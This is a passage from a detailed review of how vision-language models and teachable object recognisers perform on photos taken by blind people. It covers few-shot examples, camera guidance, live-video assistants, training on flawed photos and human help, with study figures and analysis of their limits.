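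On a test with 20 species of mostly black birds, ReCoG identified 86.3% of the photos and R2P 63.8%. Pairwise comparison with ordinary descriptions lowered accuracy to 41.8%, so comparing in pairs was not enough to produce this gain. Checking each bird separately against the stored differences raised accuracy to 74.0%. ReCoG still reached 85.0% when it described only 26 pairs of similar-looking species instead of all 190 pairs.

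ReCoG's scores on the standard collections look almost perfect, but they need careful reading. On the same 40 subjects that Seifi and colleagues used, its headline score was 97.4%. This is the average of two figures: it identified 95.0% of photos correctly, and it avoided naming a given object in 99.9% of the photos that showed something else. The second figure follows almost automatically from the first. ReCoG always picks exactly one of the 40, so its errors, 5% of the photos, are spread over 39 wrong names:

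1 − 0.05 / 39 ≈ 99.9%

The same kind of average hides R2P's false alarms. Yu and Kweon list R2P at 94.4%, the average of 91.1% on photos of the object and 97.7% on photos of other things. If an owner checked one photo of each of the 40 subjects for a particular mug, R2P would detect it in the right photo 0.911 times on average and in wrong ones 39 × 0.023 ≈ 0.90 times. About half of its positive answers would be wrong, close to what Seifi and colleagues measured.

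Future assistants may not need a separate teaching step. *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that keep a person's earlier photos and conversations in the prompt and use them to interpret new pictures. Someone who had once asked about a blue inhaler might then hear it named the next time it appeared in a photo. According to the paper, current models are still limited at this.

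Neither Ego nor ReCoG was tested on photos taken by blind people. A flawed example photo could affect these two methods more than methods that use prototypes. ReCoG stores only one photo of each object, so if a thumb covers half of the cane in that photo, ReCoG has no other photo of the cane to use.

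## Whether a few examples reduce the gap

Massiceti and colleagues, who measured CLIP's 15-point gap between blind people's photos and web images, propose few-shot learning as a cheaper remedy than retraining a large model. The company that makes the model, the developer of an app or the user could supply the examples. For this to give blind photographers better descriptions, five things have to be true:

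1. The gap comes from objects that the model does not know.
2. A few images supply what the model is missing.
3. The gain holds in real scenes, where other things surround the object.
4. Blind people can take the images.
5. A model that recognises the object better also describes the photo better.

There is stronger evidence that a few example images help a model recognise an object than that they help it describe a photo.

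### How much of the gap comes from unfamiliar objects

Disability objects are the clearest case of what CLIP has not learned to recognize, but they account for little of the 15-point gap. In clean videos, five examples reduced CLIP's shortfall on them from 17.1 points to 2.1. Only 11% of ORBIT's objects are disability objects, so this improvement raises CLIP's average on ORBIT by about 1.7 points (0.11 × 15). It does not affect the average on VizWiz-Classification, which has no disability objects.

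The examples also helped with objects that CLIP already knew, raising its accuracy on everyday objects in clean videos from 58.9% to 88.3%. Part of this rise is probably because prototypes don't use the meaning of a name, so an owner's label such as "my tilly hat upside down" can no longer cause errors.

Few-shot learning might therefore reduce the 15-point gap, even though unfamiliar objects cause little of it. But CLIP would probably also do better on web images with examples. Massiceti and colleagues did not try few-shot learning on VizWiz-Classification, MS-COCO or Open Images, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap would shrink. A fair test would give CLIP the same number of examples per label in all four datasets and compare the results.

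They did not measure whether examples make CLIP more robust to photo flaws either, but their figures allow a rough estimate for blur. About 33% of the clean frames of everyday objects were blurred, and with five examples CLIP got 11.7% of frames wrong. If the few-shot test had the same mix of frames, CLIP recognised about 64% of the blurred ones even if all its errors were on them. With names alone, it recognised roughly 51% of blurred frames, based on the average 11-point drop in accuracy from blur. The examples must have helped with blurred frames too, perhaps because some of the examples were blurred themselves.

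Massiceti and colleagues suggest using this effect on purpose, though they did not test the idea. If someone's photos often come out blurred, an app could add artificial blur to that person's examples.

Teaching an app from examples also has an inherent limit, because somebody has to know what an object is before they can teach it. The owner of a cane can name it, photograph it once and benefit for years. But many VizWiz users wanted to know what kind of soup they were holding or who a letter was for, and nobody can teach an app about a tin they have just bought and not yet identified.

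### CLIP with five examples

For the few-shot test, Massiceti and colleagues used the same paired tasks as in their test with names alone. They replaced the 20 names with a few example frames of each of the 20 objects, which they averaged into one prototype per object. A test frame counted as correctly identified if the closest prototype was that of the right object.

The test covered all 25 versions of CLIP, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples per object, and used only the network that processes images. For comparison, the researchers also tried two ways of replacing each object's name with descriptions of it written by GPT-4. The table gives the average accuracy.

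| | Name only | GPT-4 descriptions, method A | GPT-4 descriptions, method B | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: disability objects | 41.8% | 48.3% | 50.1% | 86.2% |
| Clean: everyday objects | 58.9% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 88.3% |
| Clean: gap in points | 17.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Clutter: disability objects | 25.8% | 32.1% | 34.2% | 54.5% |
| Clutter: everyday objects | 50.9% | 50.2% | 49.4% | 69.1% |
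| Clutter: gap in points | 25.1 | 18.1 | 15.2 | 14.6 |

Five examples more than doubled CLIP's accuracy on disability objects, both in clean videos and in clutter. In clutter, CLIP recognised a disability object from five examples slightly more often than it recognised an everyday object from its name.

The gap in clutter is still large. With names alone, CLIP got 74.2% of the disability frames and 49.1% of the everyday frames wrong. With five examples, those error rates fell to 45.5% and 30.9%. This narrowed the gap from 25.1 to 14.6 percentage points, but the error rate for disability frames remained about 1.5 times the rate for everyday frames.

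Taking more photos would not solve this. With 40 examples per object, the gap in clutter was still 14 to 15 points. Averaging explains why extra examples soon stop helping. Suppose that a prototype misses its ideal position for two reasons. Individual photos differ by chance, with variance *σ*², and all photos of the object share a constant error *b*. For *k* independent examples,

expected squared error = *b*² + *σ*² / *k*

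Compared with a single photo, five examples remove 80% of the chance part and 40 remove 97.5%, but no number of examples removes *b*. Frames from the same video resemble each other, so extra frames help less than the formula predicts.

Examples also helped more when a version of CLIP had originally been trained on more data. In clean videos, the remaining gap was nine to ten times as large for versions trained on fewer than 100 million image-text pairs as for those trained on at least a billion. With 40 examples, the versions with the most training data had almost no gap left in clean videos and a gap of 11.0 points in clutter. For the versions with the least training data, the gap in clutter stayed at about 18 points regardless of the number of examples.

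A few images can therefore teach a model to link an object to its name, but only if the image encoder already distinguishes that object from others. The averages in the table understate what a developer could achieve because they include eight versions trained on fewer than 100 million pairs.

### GPT-4 descriptions as a cheaper alternative

A developer can have GPT-4 describe a Braille notetaker once for all users, without anyone taking a photo. In cluttered photos, this description reduced the gap to 15.2 points, almost as much as five examples did (14.6). But the gap is a poor guide to which remedy is better for blind people, because the two reduced it in different ways.

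| Change in clutter, in points | GPT-4 descriptions, method B | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on disability objects | +8.4 | +28.7 |
| Accuracy on everyday objects | −1.5 | +18.2 |
| Gap | −9.9 | −10.5 |

CLIP correctly identified disability objects in cluttered scenes 34.2% of the time when given descriptions and 54.5% of the time when given examples. An app that is wrong about two times in three is of little use to someone looking for a cane, even if it recognises everyday objects well. The descriptions also narrowed the gap partly by making CLIP slightly worse at recognising everyday objects.

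Descriptions also can't distinguish two similar canes in the same hallway, because GPT-4 can describe a typical white cane but not the tape that one owner has wound round the handle. An app could combine the two remedies by starting with descriptions and letting people add photos of the few things they most often lose. Massiceti and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Why clutter remains a problem

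The result in clutter is hard to interpret because neither the paper nor its appendix specifies whether the example frames for that test came from clean or clutter videos.

If the prototypes came from clean videos, they represented objects on bare surfaces, while the test frames showed the same objects among other things. The ORBIT benchmark by Massiceti and colleagues uses the same setup, and prototypes were less accurate in clutter there too, by 15 points. Owners might therefore get better results by also filming an object where it usually lies.

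If the examples came from clutter videos, they already contained the clutter, and the remaining gap is harder to explain. The scores would also be too high, because ORBIT averages only 1.7 clutter videos per object, so many examples would come from the same video as the test frames. CLIP could then get the right answer by matching the desk rather than the Braille display. The paper does not mention keeping examples and test frames in separate videos, so the clean test may have the same problem, though in a milder form because it has about six videos per object.

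Captions name mugs far more often than they name Braille notetakers, so when a frame shows both, the image encoder's list of numbers may mostly reflect the mug. That would explain why the gap nearly disappears in clean videos, where the notetaker is alone on a table. If so, more examples of cluttered frames wouldn't help, because the numbers for each one would still mostly reflect the mug.

Another possibility is that disability objects take up less of the picture. A cane is long and thin, so a photo of a whole cane is mostly background.

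Researchers could test both ideas with existing data, because the ORBIT team drew a box around the object in the clutter videos. They could crop each frame to its box and run the few-shot test again. If the gap fell to about 2 points, the surroundings would be the cause, and an app that found the object's outline before naming it could remove most of the gap. If the gap stayed near 15 points, the cause would be the objects or the way people filmed them in clutter.

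### Whether blind people can take the example photos

Blind people can quickly teach an object recogniser, but their results vary widely. In an early study, *People with Visual Impairment Training Personal Object Recognizers*, Kacorri, Kitani and colleagues (2017) asked eight blind and two sighted people to photograph objects and label them. An app then adapted an existing network to each person's photos. Accuracy was above 90% for some of the blind participants. *Teachable Object Recognizers for the Blind* (2019), a later overview, cites the study as evidence that a recogniser trained by its user on a few objects can be more robust than a generic one.

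Participants took about 65 seconds on average to take 30 photos of an object, or 2.2 seconds per photo. At that pace, the five photos that CLIP needed would take 11 seconds, and five photos of each of 20 objects would take less than four minutes. Participants worried about whether their photos were good, which side of a package had the distinguishing information and how far away to hold the phone, rather than about speed.

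*Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) describes MYCam, an app that helps blind users check the photos they take to train an object recognizer. After each photo, the app warns the user if the object is cut off or too small, the picture is blurred, or a hand is visible. After 30 photos, it reports how many had each problem and how much the distance, viewpoint and background varied. The user can then keep the set or start again.

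Twelve blind people aged 32 to 70 tried MYCam at home. They trained it to recognize three snack bags, Fritos, Cheetos and Lays, and then tested it on new photos. Hong and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by choosing bags that were the same size, weighed nearly the same and felt alike, with shiny surfaces that changed shape with handling.

| Photos used to test each person's recogniser | Average accuracy |
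|---|---|
| The person's own | 65% |
| All 12 participants' | 51% |
| Nine blind people's, from an earlier study | 52% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. Nine of the 12 recognisers did better on their owner's photos than on the pooled ones, which supports the idea that a personal recogniser benefits from its owner's habits. If someone always holds a bag at the same angle, the examples and the later photos will match. But participants took very few test photos. One person's score is based on only three, so the 65% is a rough figure.

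The warnings may have improved the photos. The object was partly out of frame in 56% of participants' first photos and in 37% of their last. Five people chose to retake at least one set, and the average number of cropped photos in those sets fell from 19.5 to 15.8 out of 30. Four of the five then had a recogniser that worked better on the pooled photos. Practice alone could also explain these changes, since nobody used the app without the warnings. The warnings were often wrong, and their correlation with a researcher's judgement of the photos ranged from 0.23 to 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

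The feedback more than doubled the time per object, to 144 seconds, and seven of the 12 participants found taking 30 photos tedious. The woman with the most accurate recogniser was neutral about how well it worked, because it had taken "so much work to get that small amount of performance". Another participant said she was satisfied with hers, although it was right only 40% of the time. She thought its mistakes with the Fritos were probably her own fault.

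These results probably understate what blind people could achieve with a current model. MYCam retrained only the last layer of Inception V3, an older network trained on ImageNet. A vision-language model may also be able to tell crisp packets apart without any teaching, since their names are printed in large letters and GPT-4.1 could name nearly all the products in blind people's clear photos. Teaching is more useful for things without a printed name, such as a cane or a set of keys, but MYCam's users did not try those.

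ORBIT provides evidence about such objects. In its full collection, 97 people filmed 588 objects, and 77 of those people met the benchmark's requirements, such as having both clean and clutter videos of an object. Most contributors therefore managed a fairly demanding procedure, although they had instructions and a team checked their videos.

That help also matters for the CLIP result, because its five examples were random frames from footage that someone had already checked. A person who stands in one spot and takes five photos gets nearly identical pictures, and if the first misses half the object, the rest probably do too. Short videos from several positions would be closer to what the experiment used.

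According to Microsoft Research, the company's free Seeing AI app now includes Find My Things, a recogniser that blind and low-vision people can teach to find their belongings. Morrison, Grayson and colleagues describe its design and evaluation in *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI* (2023). Much of the design work went into what they call the teaching loop, which they consider critical to making such apps useful. Finding a known object is easier than describing an unknown one, because the user has already told the app what to look for.

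### From a name to a description

Recognising an object gives an app only its name, and a useful description often needs more. Suppose an app has learned to recognise someone's talking-book player from five photos labelled "Victor Reader Stream". The owner may want to know whether the headphones are plugged in or which side the buttons are on, and the labels don't include that. If the app mistakes another object for the player and passes the name to a vision-language model, the model may describe buttons that aren't there.

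Massiceti and colleagues scored CLIP on choosing among 20 labels and did not have any model write a caption. The most direct test of captions would have a vision-language model describe a person's new photos with and without that person's labelled photos in the prompt, and let blind people judge the results. The experiments on VizWiz photos instead fill the prompt with other people's photos, each with a question and its answer, and then ask about a new photo. These examples show the model what kind of answer to give, but they seldom show the object in the new photo.

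The choice of examples in the prompt can make a large difference. *Advancing Multimodal In-Context Learning in Large Vision-Language Models with Task-aware Demonstrations* (Li, 2025) compares several ways of choosing four examples.

| How the four examples were chosen | Accuracy on VizWiz questions, average of five models |
|---|---|
| At random | 41.9% |
| Most similar photos | 40.6% |
| Most similar photos and questions | 43.8% |
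| By Lever-LM, an earlier network trained to choose examples | 46.8% |
| By SabER, Li's own network for choosing examples | 50.8% |

Choosing similar-looking photos as examples worked slightly worse than choosing at random. If the models learned from the examples what the object was, similar photos should have helped more than random ones. The networks that chose well were trained on a large collection of labelled VizWiz photos, so the method needs far more than four examples in total.

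In a second study, *CAMA*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) put eight random VizWiz examples in the prompt. InternVL2.5 answered 58.3% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-VL 57.4%, while LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2 stayed below 39%. Adjusting how much weight the models gave each example raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.5 points. The researchers warn that examples can also make a model less accurate than it is with none. Neither their results table nor the one in Li's earlier study includes a score without examples, so they don't show whether the examples helped on VizWiz.

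A model could make a clear gain on VizWiz without getting better at recognizing what is in the photos. In the abstention test by Zhang and colleagues, "unanswerable" was the official answer to about a third of the VizWiz questions. A few examples with that reply could teach a model to use the word, which alone could add up to 32 points on such a test. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, from October 2026, describes learning an "I don't know" reply as this kind of shortcut. It also says it is contested whether current models truly learn from the pictures in a prompt.

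Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, gave OpenFlamingo, an older model, questions about web images. Its accuracy rose steadily as they added examples from the same dataset, but rose little or not at all when the examples came from a different dataset with the same type of question. Much of the benefit seems to have come from learning the answer format. The scoring required an exact match, so a correct two-word answer counted as wrong if the official answer had only one word.

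They then tried newer models and included worked reasoning in the examples. The number and choice of examples still made little difference for most models, and some got worse with more examples. LLaVA-CoT, a model trained to reason in steps, answered 91.5% of a set of science questions correctly with one example and 84.8% with eight. When the examples included reasoning in the format it was trained on, its score fell less, from 92.8% to 90.5%.

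*True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025) reports results for Qwen2-VL with and without examples on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about web images. The model scored 78.6% with no examples, 78.7% with examples that lacked their pictures and 79.1% with four complete examples. It could already do this task, so the examples had little to add. They might help more with an unfamiliar object, because the model would then need information that only the examples contain.

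### Past users' questions in the prompt

The best result on blind people's photos came from an experiment with no example photos in the prompt. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual Questions*, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025) wanted descriptions that answer a user's question before the user asks it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 VizWiz photos without the questions people had asked about them. For each photo, software found the four most similar photos among 491 others and added only the questions asked about those four to the prompt. A photo of a food packet might bring up earlier questions about cooking times and expiry dates.

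| | With four past questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Description answered the hidden question | 76.1% | 63.0% |
| Researchers preferred this description | 54.3% | 20.7% |

In the remaining 25.0% of comparisons, the researchers had no preference. Both descriptions answered the question for 57 photos, and neither did for 21. The totals imply that only the description with past questions answered it for 13 photos, and only the other description did for one. That split is very unlikely to be chance, even in a small test. But the researchers judged the descriptions themselves, and blind users might have judged them differently. Gemini may also have seen some of the photos in training, since they come from a dataset released in 2018.

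This is an improvement for a blind photographer and requires no effort from the user, but it has little to do with unfamiliar objects. The past questions gave Gemini more information about what people want to know, so it mentioned the sodium content or said that no nutritional information was visible. They gave it no new information about what things look like. In one photo, the temperature was set to 75 degrees, which Gemini read as 73 without the past questions and as 77 with them.

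## Camera guidance, better training data and human help

Example photos and past users' questions can't restore a label that the photographer cut off. Someone has to take another picture, build a model that works on the first one, or look at the object for the user.

| Remedy | Who does the work | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps or spoken directions | The photographer, for every photo | Bad framing and wrong distance |
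| Live video | The photographer, by moving the phone and asking | Details that a single photo misses |
| Training on flawed photos | The developer, once per model | Models' weakness on blur, rotation and cropping |
| Repairing photos or combining frames | The developer | Rotation, small text, one bad frame among good ones |
| Collecting blind people's photos | The developer and the people who contribute | Training data that lack such photos and objects |
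| Calling a person | The human helper | Photos the model can't read, and mistakes too serious to risk |

### Beeps and spoken directions

Blind photographers most often report trouble with framing. In the 2022 study by Hong and colleagues, nine of the 12 participants reported it, compared with two each for focus, holding the camera steady and lighting. Some may not have known that their photos were blurred, since taking a blurred photo feels the same as taking a sharp one.

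The simplest guidance software finds the object in the camera preview and turns its distance from the centre into sound. The assistant in *AIDEN* (2025) works like a Geiger counter, with beeps and vibrations that speed up as the object nears the centre. The rate is inversely proportional to the distance *d*:

beeps per second = *k* / *d*

If *k* is 400, the user hears one beep per second when the object is 400 pixels off centre, two at 200 pixels and eight at 50. The beeps don't indicate which direction the object is in, so the user has to move the phone and listen to whether they speed up.

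Telling users where an item is in the frame removes that trial and error. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) describes a prototype for blind people who sell things online. It divides the picture into a three-by-three grid, looks for the item every tenth of a second and announces which square it is in. When four blind or low-vision people tried it, their items were on average 46 pixels from the centre, compared with 123 pixels with Seeing AI and 127 with an iPad's ordinary camera. One participant, who used to have her parents check her photos, felt she could now manage alone.

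Four people are too few for a precise estimate. Centring a tin in the photo also doesn't ensure that its label faces the camera. The software has to detect an object before it can guide anyone to it, and this prototype used a detector for the 80 object categories in MS-COCO, which include bottles and cups but not Braille displays. Such guidance may therefore fail on the same objects as description models.

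Google's Guided Frame began as a way to get faces into the picture. It now uses Gemini, a general model, to give users a fuller description of what is in view than just telling them there is a face, according to Google's *7 ways we're making Android more accessible*. The feature works only on Google's Pixel phones, from the Pixel 6 onwards, according to Google's *Use accessibility features with your Camera app*.

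An app can also suggest a correction after the user has taken a photo. Early vision-language models were bad at this. In *VIAssist* (2024), GPT-4V gave general tips when a photo missed the text on a street sign. One was to review the picture and make sure the text was readable, which a blind person can't do.

In *Right this way*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained open models to predict which way to move the camera. They used VizWiz photos in which the area that answered the user's question was already marked, and cropped out some of that area. The correct advice was to move the camera towards the missing side if the model then answered the question wrongly, and to leave the picture alone if it still answered correctly. The best trained model chose the correct advice three percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

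For their test data, Liu and colleagues asked 26 people to look through about 1,400 VizWiz photos that did not answer the user's question. According to the final labels, moving the camera in a particular direction might reveal the answer for 291 photos, about a fifth, and probably would not for 230. The annotators disagreed about most of the others. They saw only the still photo, whereas an app with a live camera can check what comes into view after each move.

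### Live video

Guided Vision, Google's mode for blind users of Gemini Live, relies on this kind of checking. Keverenge reports that it can prompt the user to pan right, tilt down or step back, and then respond to the new view. According to Digital Matters' summary of Google's announcement, Aira's interpreters spent tens of thousands of hours on data for training it, and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers tried the model. Those figures don't measure how often the directions lead to a readable label.

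An earlier product, the live video mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2024, had trouble timing its advice. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) watched eight blind or low-vision people use it. It did well when a user held something still and asked about it. When one man wanted to know what was on a chocolate wrapper, ChatGPT had him tilt it away from the light until the glare was gone, then read the label to him.

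ChatGPT did badly when users asked it to speak up at the right moment. One participant asked it to tell him when the label on a spice bottle was readable. ChatGPT agreed but stayed silent as he slowly turned the bottle all the way around, so he guessed that it couldn't read the label. Another participant had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it. ChatGPT also promised a third participant that it would give descriptions as he moved the camera, without his having to ask, but then gave none. A user who believes such a promise may take silence to mean that nothing is there.

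Even an app that does speak up may do so too late. *Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured median waits of two to three seconds for a reply from two live video assistants. In 2.8 seconds, someone panning at 20 degrees per second turns the phone 56 degrees, roughly the full width of the picture on a phone held upright. The umbrella may therefore be out of view by the time the user hears about it. Ryskeldiev's prototype checked the picture every tenth of a second, in which the same phone turns two degrees. It is therefore better to use fast beeps for aiming and a slower model for reading what the user has aimed at.

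Zhao and colleagues compared their own live assistant, VIA-Agent, with the live video mode of Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese app, and with Be My AI, which worked from single photos. Nine blind and low-vision people used all three to find their way to places and to pick out an item from others on high, middle and low surfaces.

| | Be My AI (photos) | Doubao (live video) | VIA-Agent (live video) |
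|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that identified the item correctly | 30.8% | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| Average time to find and pick up the item | 154 seconds | 82 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Median wait for a reply | 7.4 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

Be My AI and Doubao use different models, so the 58-point difference between them is not due to video alone. The task also favoured video, because a person searching a shelf with single photos will often fail to capture the item. Video's advantage would probably be smaller for someone already holding a tin.

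Comparing VIA-Agent with Doubao is fairer, because both use live video and models from the Doubao family. Zhao and colleagues instructed VIA-Agent to restate the user's goal before each reply, keep replies short, flag uncertain claims and withhold the least certain ones. Users spent 17 fewer seconds per item with VIA-Agent than with Doubao. VIA-Agent's success rate across all tasks was also higher (88.9% compared with 80.3%), but with nine participants that difference could be due to chance.

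All of these studies are small, and some participants don't represent the intended users. Three of the eight volunteers in *I Can See Forever!* (2025), another test of live video models, were sighted people wearing blindfolds, who had no practice aiming a camera without looking.

### Training on flawed photos

Developers can also change the model so that it needs less help from the photographer. IBM's entry won the 2020 VizWiz captioning contest largely by adding parts that suited blind people's photos. Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues (2020), in *Image Captioning as an Assistive Technology*, describe three of them:

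- An image encoder that other researchers had trained on billions of Instagram photos. It raised the CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human captions, by 10 points over a standard encoder.
- A text reader that tried each photo in four orientations and kept the one that gave the most recognisable words.
- A mechanism that could copy words from the photo straight into the caption, so the model could name a brand that it had never met in a training caption.

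Dognin and colleagues suspect that the encoder helped because Instagram photos, like VizWiz photos, come from phones. The large number of Instagram photos could also explain the gain.

Yu, Nikandrou and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment*, tried to make a model indifferent to photo flaws. They started from AoANet, one of the three designs in the 2020 captioning experiment, and trained it as follows:

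1. They copied every VizWiz training photo and damaged the copy with blur, cropping, a change of contrast, a blanked-out rectangle, or a rotation or flip. The mix of damage followed the mix of flaws in VizWiz.
2. They gave the damaged copy the same captions as the original, and trained one branch of the model on the originals and a second branch on the copies.
3. In one version they added a penalty for disagreement between the branches, where λ sets its strength:

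total error = caption error of both branches + λ × difference between their predictions

| CIDEr score | AoANet | With damaged copies | With damaged copies and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test photos | 60.47 | 62.30 | 62.62 |
| Validation photos, easy | 62.10 | 62.92 | 63.09 |
| Validation photos, medium | 53.39 | 52.80 | 53.98 |
| Validation photos, hard | 37.11 | 40.00 | 37.65 |

The gain was about two points on the test photos. On the hard photos, which most workers had found too poor to caption, it was nearly three points, but the penalty removed most of that. Some of the two-point gain may come from a newer image encoder rather than the damaged copies, because the new versions used an encoder from 2021, while AoANet's test score matches the one published in 2020.

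Training on real photos helped far more. In the 2020 experiment, training on VizWiz photos instead of web images tripled AoANet's score, partly because the model learned the style of the workers who wrote the VizWiz captions. Some of the artificial damage was also unrealistic. For instance, flipping a photo vertically produces mirror writing, which a blind photographer's phone would not record.

Artificial images can work very well if they are realistic, as Jangra and colleagues' Braille images were. Blur and bad framing are probably harder to imitate than Braille dots, because they vary with the phone, the light and the person's hands.

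### Repairing photos and combining frames

Some flaws can be corrected before the model describes the photo. Turning a sideways photo upright loses no information, as IBM's text reader showed. Enlarging small details can also help, and probably did when GPT-5.6 Sol read Braille using tools to crop and enlarge the photo.

Blur destroys detail, so several sharp labels can produce the same blurred one. Software that sharpens a badly blurred label therefore has to choose a likely original. If it turns a blurred "Sprite Zero" into a sharp "Pepsi Zero", the description model receives a clear picture of the wrong brand, with no sign that the label was hard to read. Developers who add a sharpening step should also give the model the original photo.

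Another option is to take several pictures and use the best. If each picture has a probability *p* of being readable, and the pictures are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* is readable is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 60%, the chance that at least one of three independent pictures is good is 94%. Frames from one short video are far from independent, because the same thumb or bad light may spoil them all. The app also has to identify the good frame. On the ORBIT benchmark, taking the most frequent answer over a whole cluttered video was only modestly more accurate than judging single frames.

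When a medicine box has the drug's name on one side and the dose on another, the app has to combine what different frames show instead of voting between them. It also has to keep track of whether the frames all show the same box.

### Collecting photos with blind people

Blind people's photos are scarce partly because of privacy. Removing private photos from VizWiz before its release protected the photographers, but it left the public training data with few of the documents, such as prescriptions, where a mistake does the most harm. Asking people to take new photos doesn't fully solve this because, as Garg and colleagues note, contributors find it hard to keep private things out of the background, even with training.

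Companies can collect material that university researchers couldn't publish. *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* (Danielsen, 2025) reports that Aira's contribution to the AI interpreter the two companies announced in 2025 included real-world data from its service. If such data stay inside the companies, outside researchers can't use them to train or test other models.

The other obstacle is labeling. Paid workers can label only what they can make out, so the worst photos end up with few labels or none. Even after months of work, Garg and colleagues had to drop a third of their flawed product photos.

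ORBIT avoided this difficulty by having owners film things they could already name. A blurred frame of someone's door keys has a correct label even if no sighted person could recognise the keys. The same method would work for shopping if contributors photographed products whose names they knew from a receipt or a barcode. It would not produce natural questions about unknown objects, which VizWiz provides.

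### When to call a person

A person is the better choice when the extra accuracy is worth the cost of the call. Let *p* be the probability that the app is right and *q* the probability that the person is right. Let *L* again be the harm of a wrong description, and *c* the cost of the call in money, time and privacy, both measured against the benefit of one right description. The app is then worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) and the call is worth *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) − *c*, so calling is better if

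(*q* − *p*)(1 + *L*) > *c*

Suppose the app is right 75% of the time, the person is right 95% of the time, and the burden of calling equals the benefit of one right description. Calling is then worthwhile only if *L* is above 4, meaning that a wrong description does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. This might be the case for someone checking for an allergen.

For many people *c* is high. Chang and colleagues put the price of a professional service such as Aira at $65 a month, and volunteers are not always available. Live helpers also have to look, decide what matters and speak almost at once, which is tiring and can lead to mistakes. They may also see whatever else is in the room. Only three of the 12 participants in the 2024 study by Hong and Kacorri asked sighted people nearby to check their photos, and only one used a remote service for this.

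A human helper should have a live view, or at least be able to ask for another photo. Forwarding the original picture would often not help much, because the photo did not contain the answer to about three in ten VizWiz questions. On a video call, the helper can ask the user to turn a box around.

Some services combine AI with human help. According to Aira's *Meet Project Astra*, human interpreters supervised the company's AI interpreter for safety during its trial. This is a sensible way to test an unproven system with people who can't see its mistakes, but it doesn't save interpreters' time or protect users' privacy, which are two of the main reasons for using AI.

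### Who should adapt

Garg and colleagues object that research has focused on getting blind people to take better photos and paid much less attention to how models perform when a good photo isn't possible. Many of the people they surveyed still found taking a good photo the hardest part of the process, even with the guidance in current apps. Guidance also adds time to every photo. In the study of the training app MYCam, feedback more than doubled the time per object.

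The same researchers found that GPT-4.1 was about 24 points more accurate on clear photos than on flawed ones, so guiding people to take better photos might prevent most of its errors without any change to the model. Yu and colleagues got a much smaller improvement by adding damaged copies of photos to their training data. The 24-point difference is only a rough estimate of what guidance could achieve, because guidance may not make every photo flawless and the products in the two groups may not have been equally easy to recognise.

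The right remedy depends on whether the photo contains the answer. People could identify every product in that test, so the models were at fault, and developers can reasonably be expected to fix the errors. By contrast, nearly all of the VizWiz photos of medicine packages showed too little to answer the user's question with certainty. Training could not have changed that, and the user needed to take another photo or get help from a person.

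An app that used GPT-4.1 and asked for a new photo whenever it detected a flaw would have made people retake three out of four flawed product photos unnecessarily, because the model already had the right answer. Guidance is worth the user's time when the app can identify what is missing, such as the side of the box with the dose.

Better handling of flawed photos would also help with pictures that blind people didn't take. Ryskeldiev describes a study of online marketplaces in which eight of 12 low-vision participants had trouble with sellers' photos, which were often blurred or low in contrast. Camera guidance for buyers can't improve these photos because the sellers take them.

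### What newer models change

A third view is that neither side needs to make a special effort, because general progress will close the gap. Some results support it. The largest versions of CLIP had a much smaller gap than the small ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol read photographed Braille far more accurately than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did without tools. Models' instructions to blind users have also gone from reviewing their own pictures to directing the camera, so progress in models also improves guidance.

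A model can become more accurate on blind people's photos without narrowing the gap between them and sighted people's photos. Suppose an old model is right on 60% of blind people's photos and 75% of sighted people's, and a new one is right on 80% and 95%. The gap is still 15 points, but the error rate on blind people's photos has risen from 1.6 times the rate on sighted people's to four times.

The product test shows a similar pattern between weaker and stronger models. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by fewer percentage points than Llama 3.2's from clear to flawed photos, so by that measure the better model has the smaller gap. But Llama's error rate was four times as high on flawed photos as on clear ones, while GPT-4.1's was about 17 times as high. GPT-4.1 is clearly the better model for a blind user, but because it rarely makes errors on clear photos, a sighted developer who tests it on those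 could greatly overestimate its reliability.

Comparisons across time are also weak because the test usually changes along with the model. The 2020 captioning models were given CIDEr scores on VizWiz photos, for example, while the 2025 models had to name products. A developer could learn more by running an old and a new model on the same matched photos by blind and sighted people, and scoring all the descriptions by the same rules. If the new model also had access to the live camera, the test would have to count the time and the number of attempts each person needed, because otherwise the model's score would include the photographer's work.
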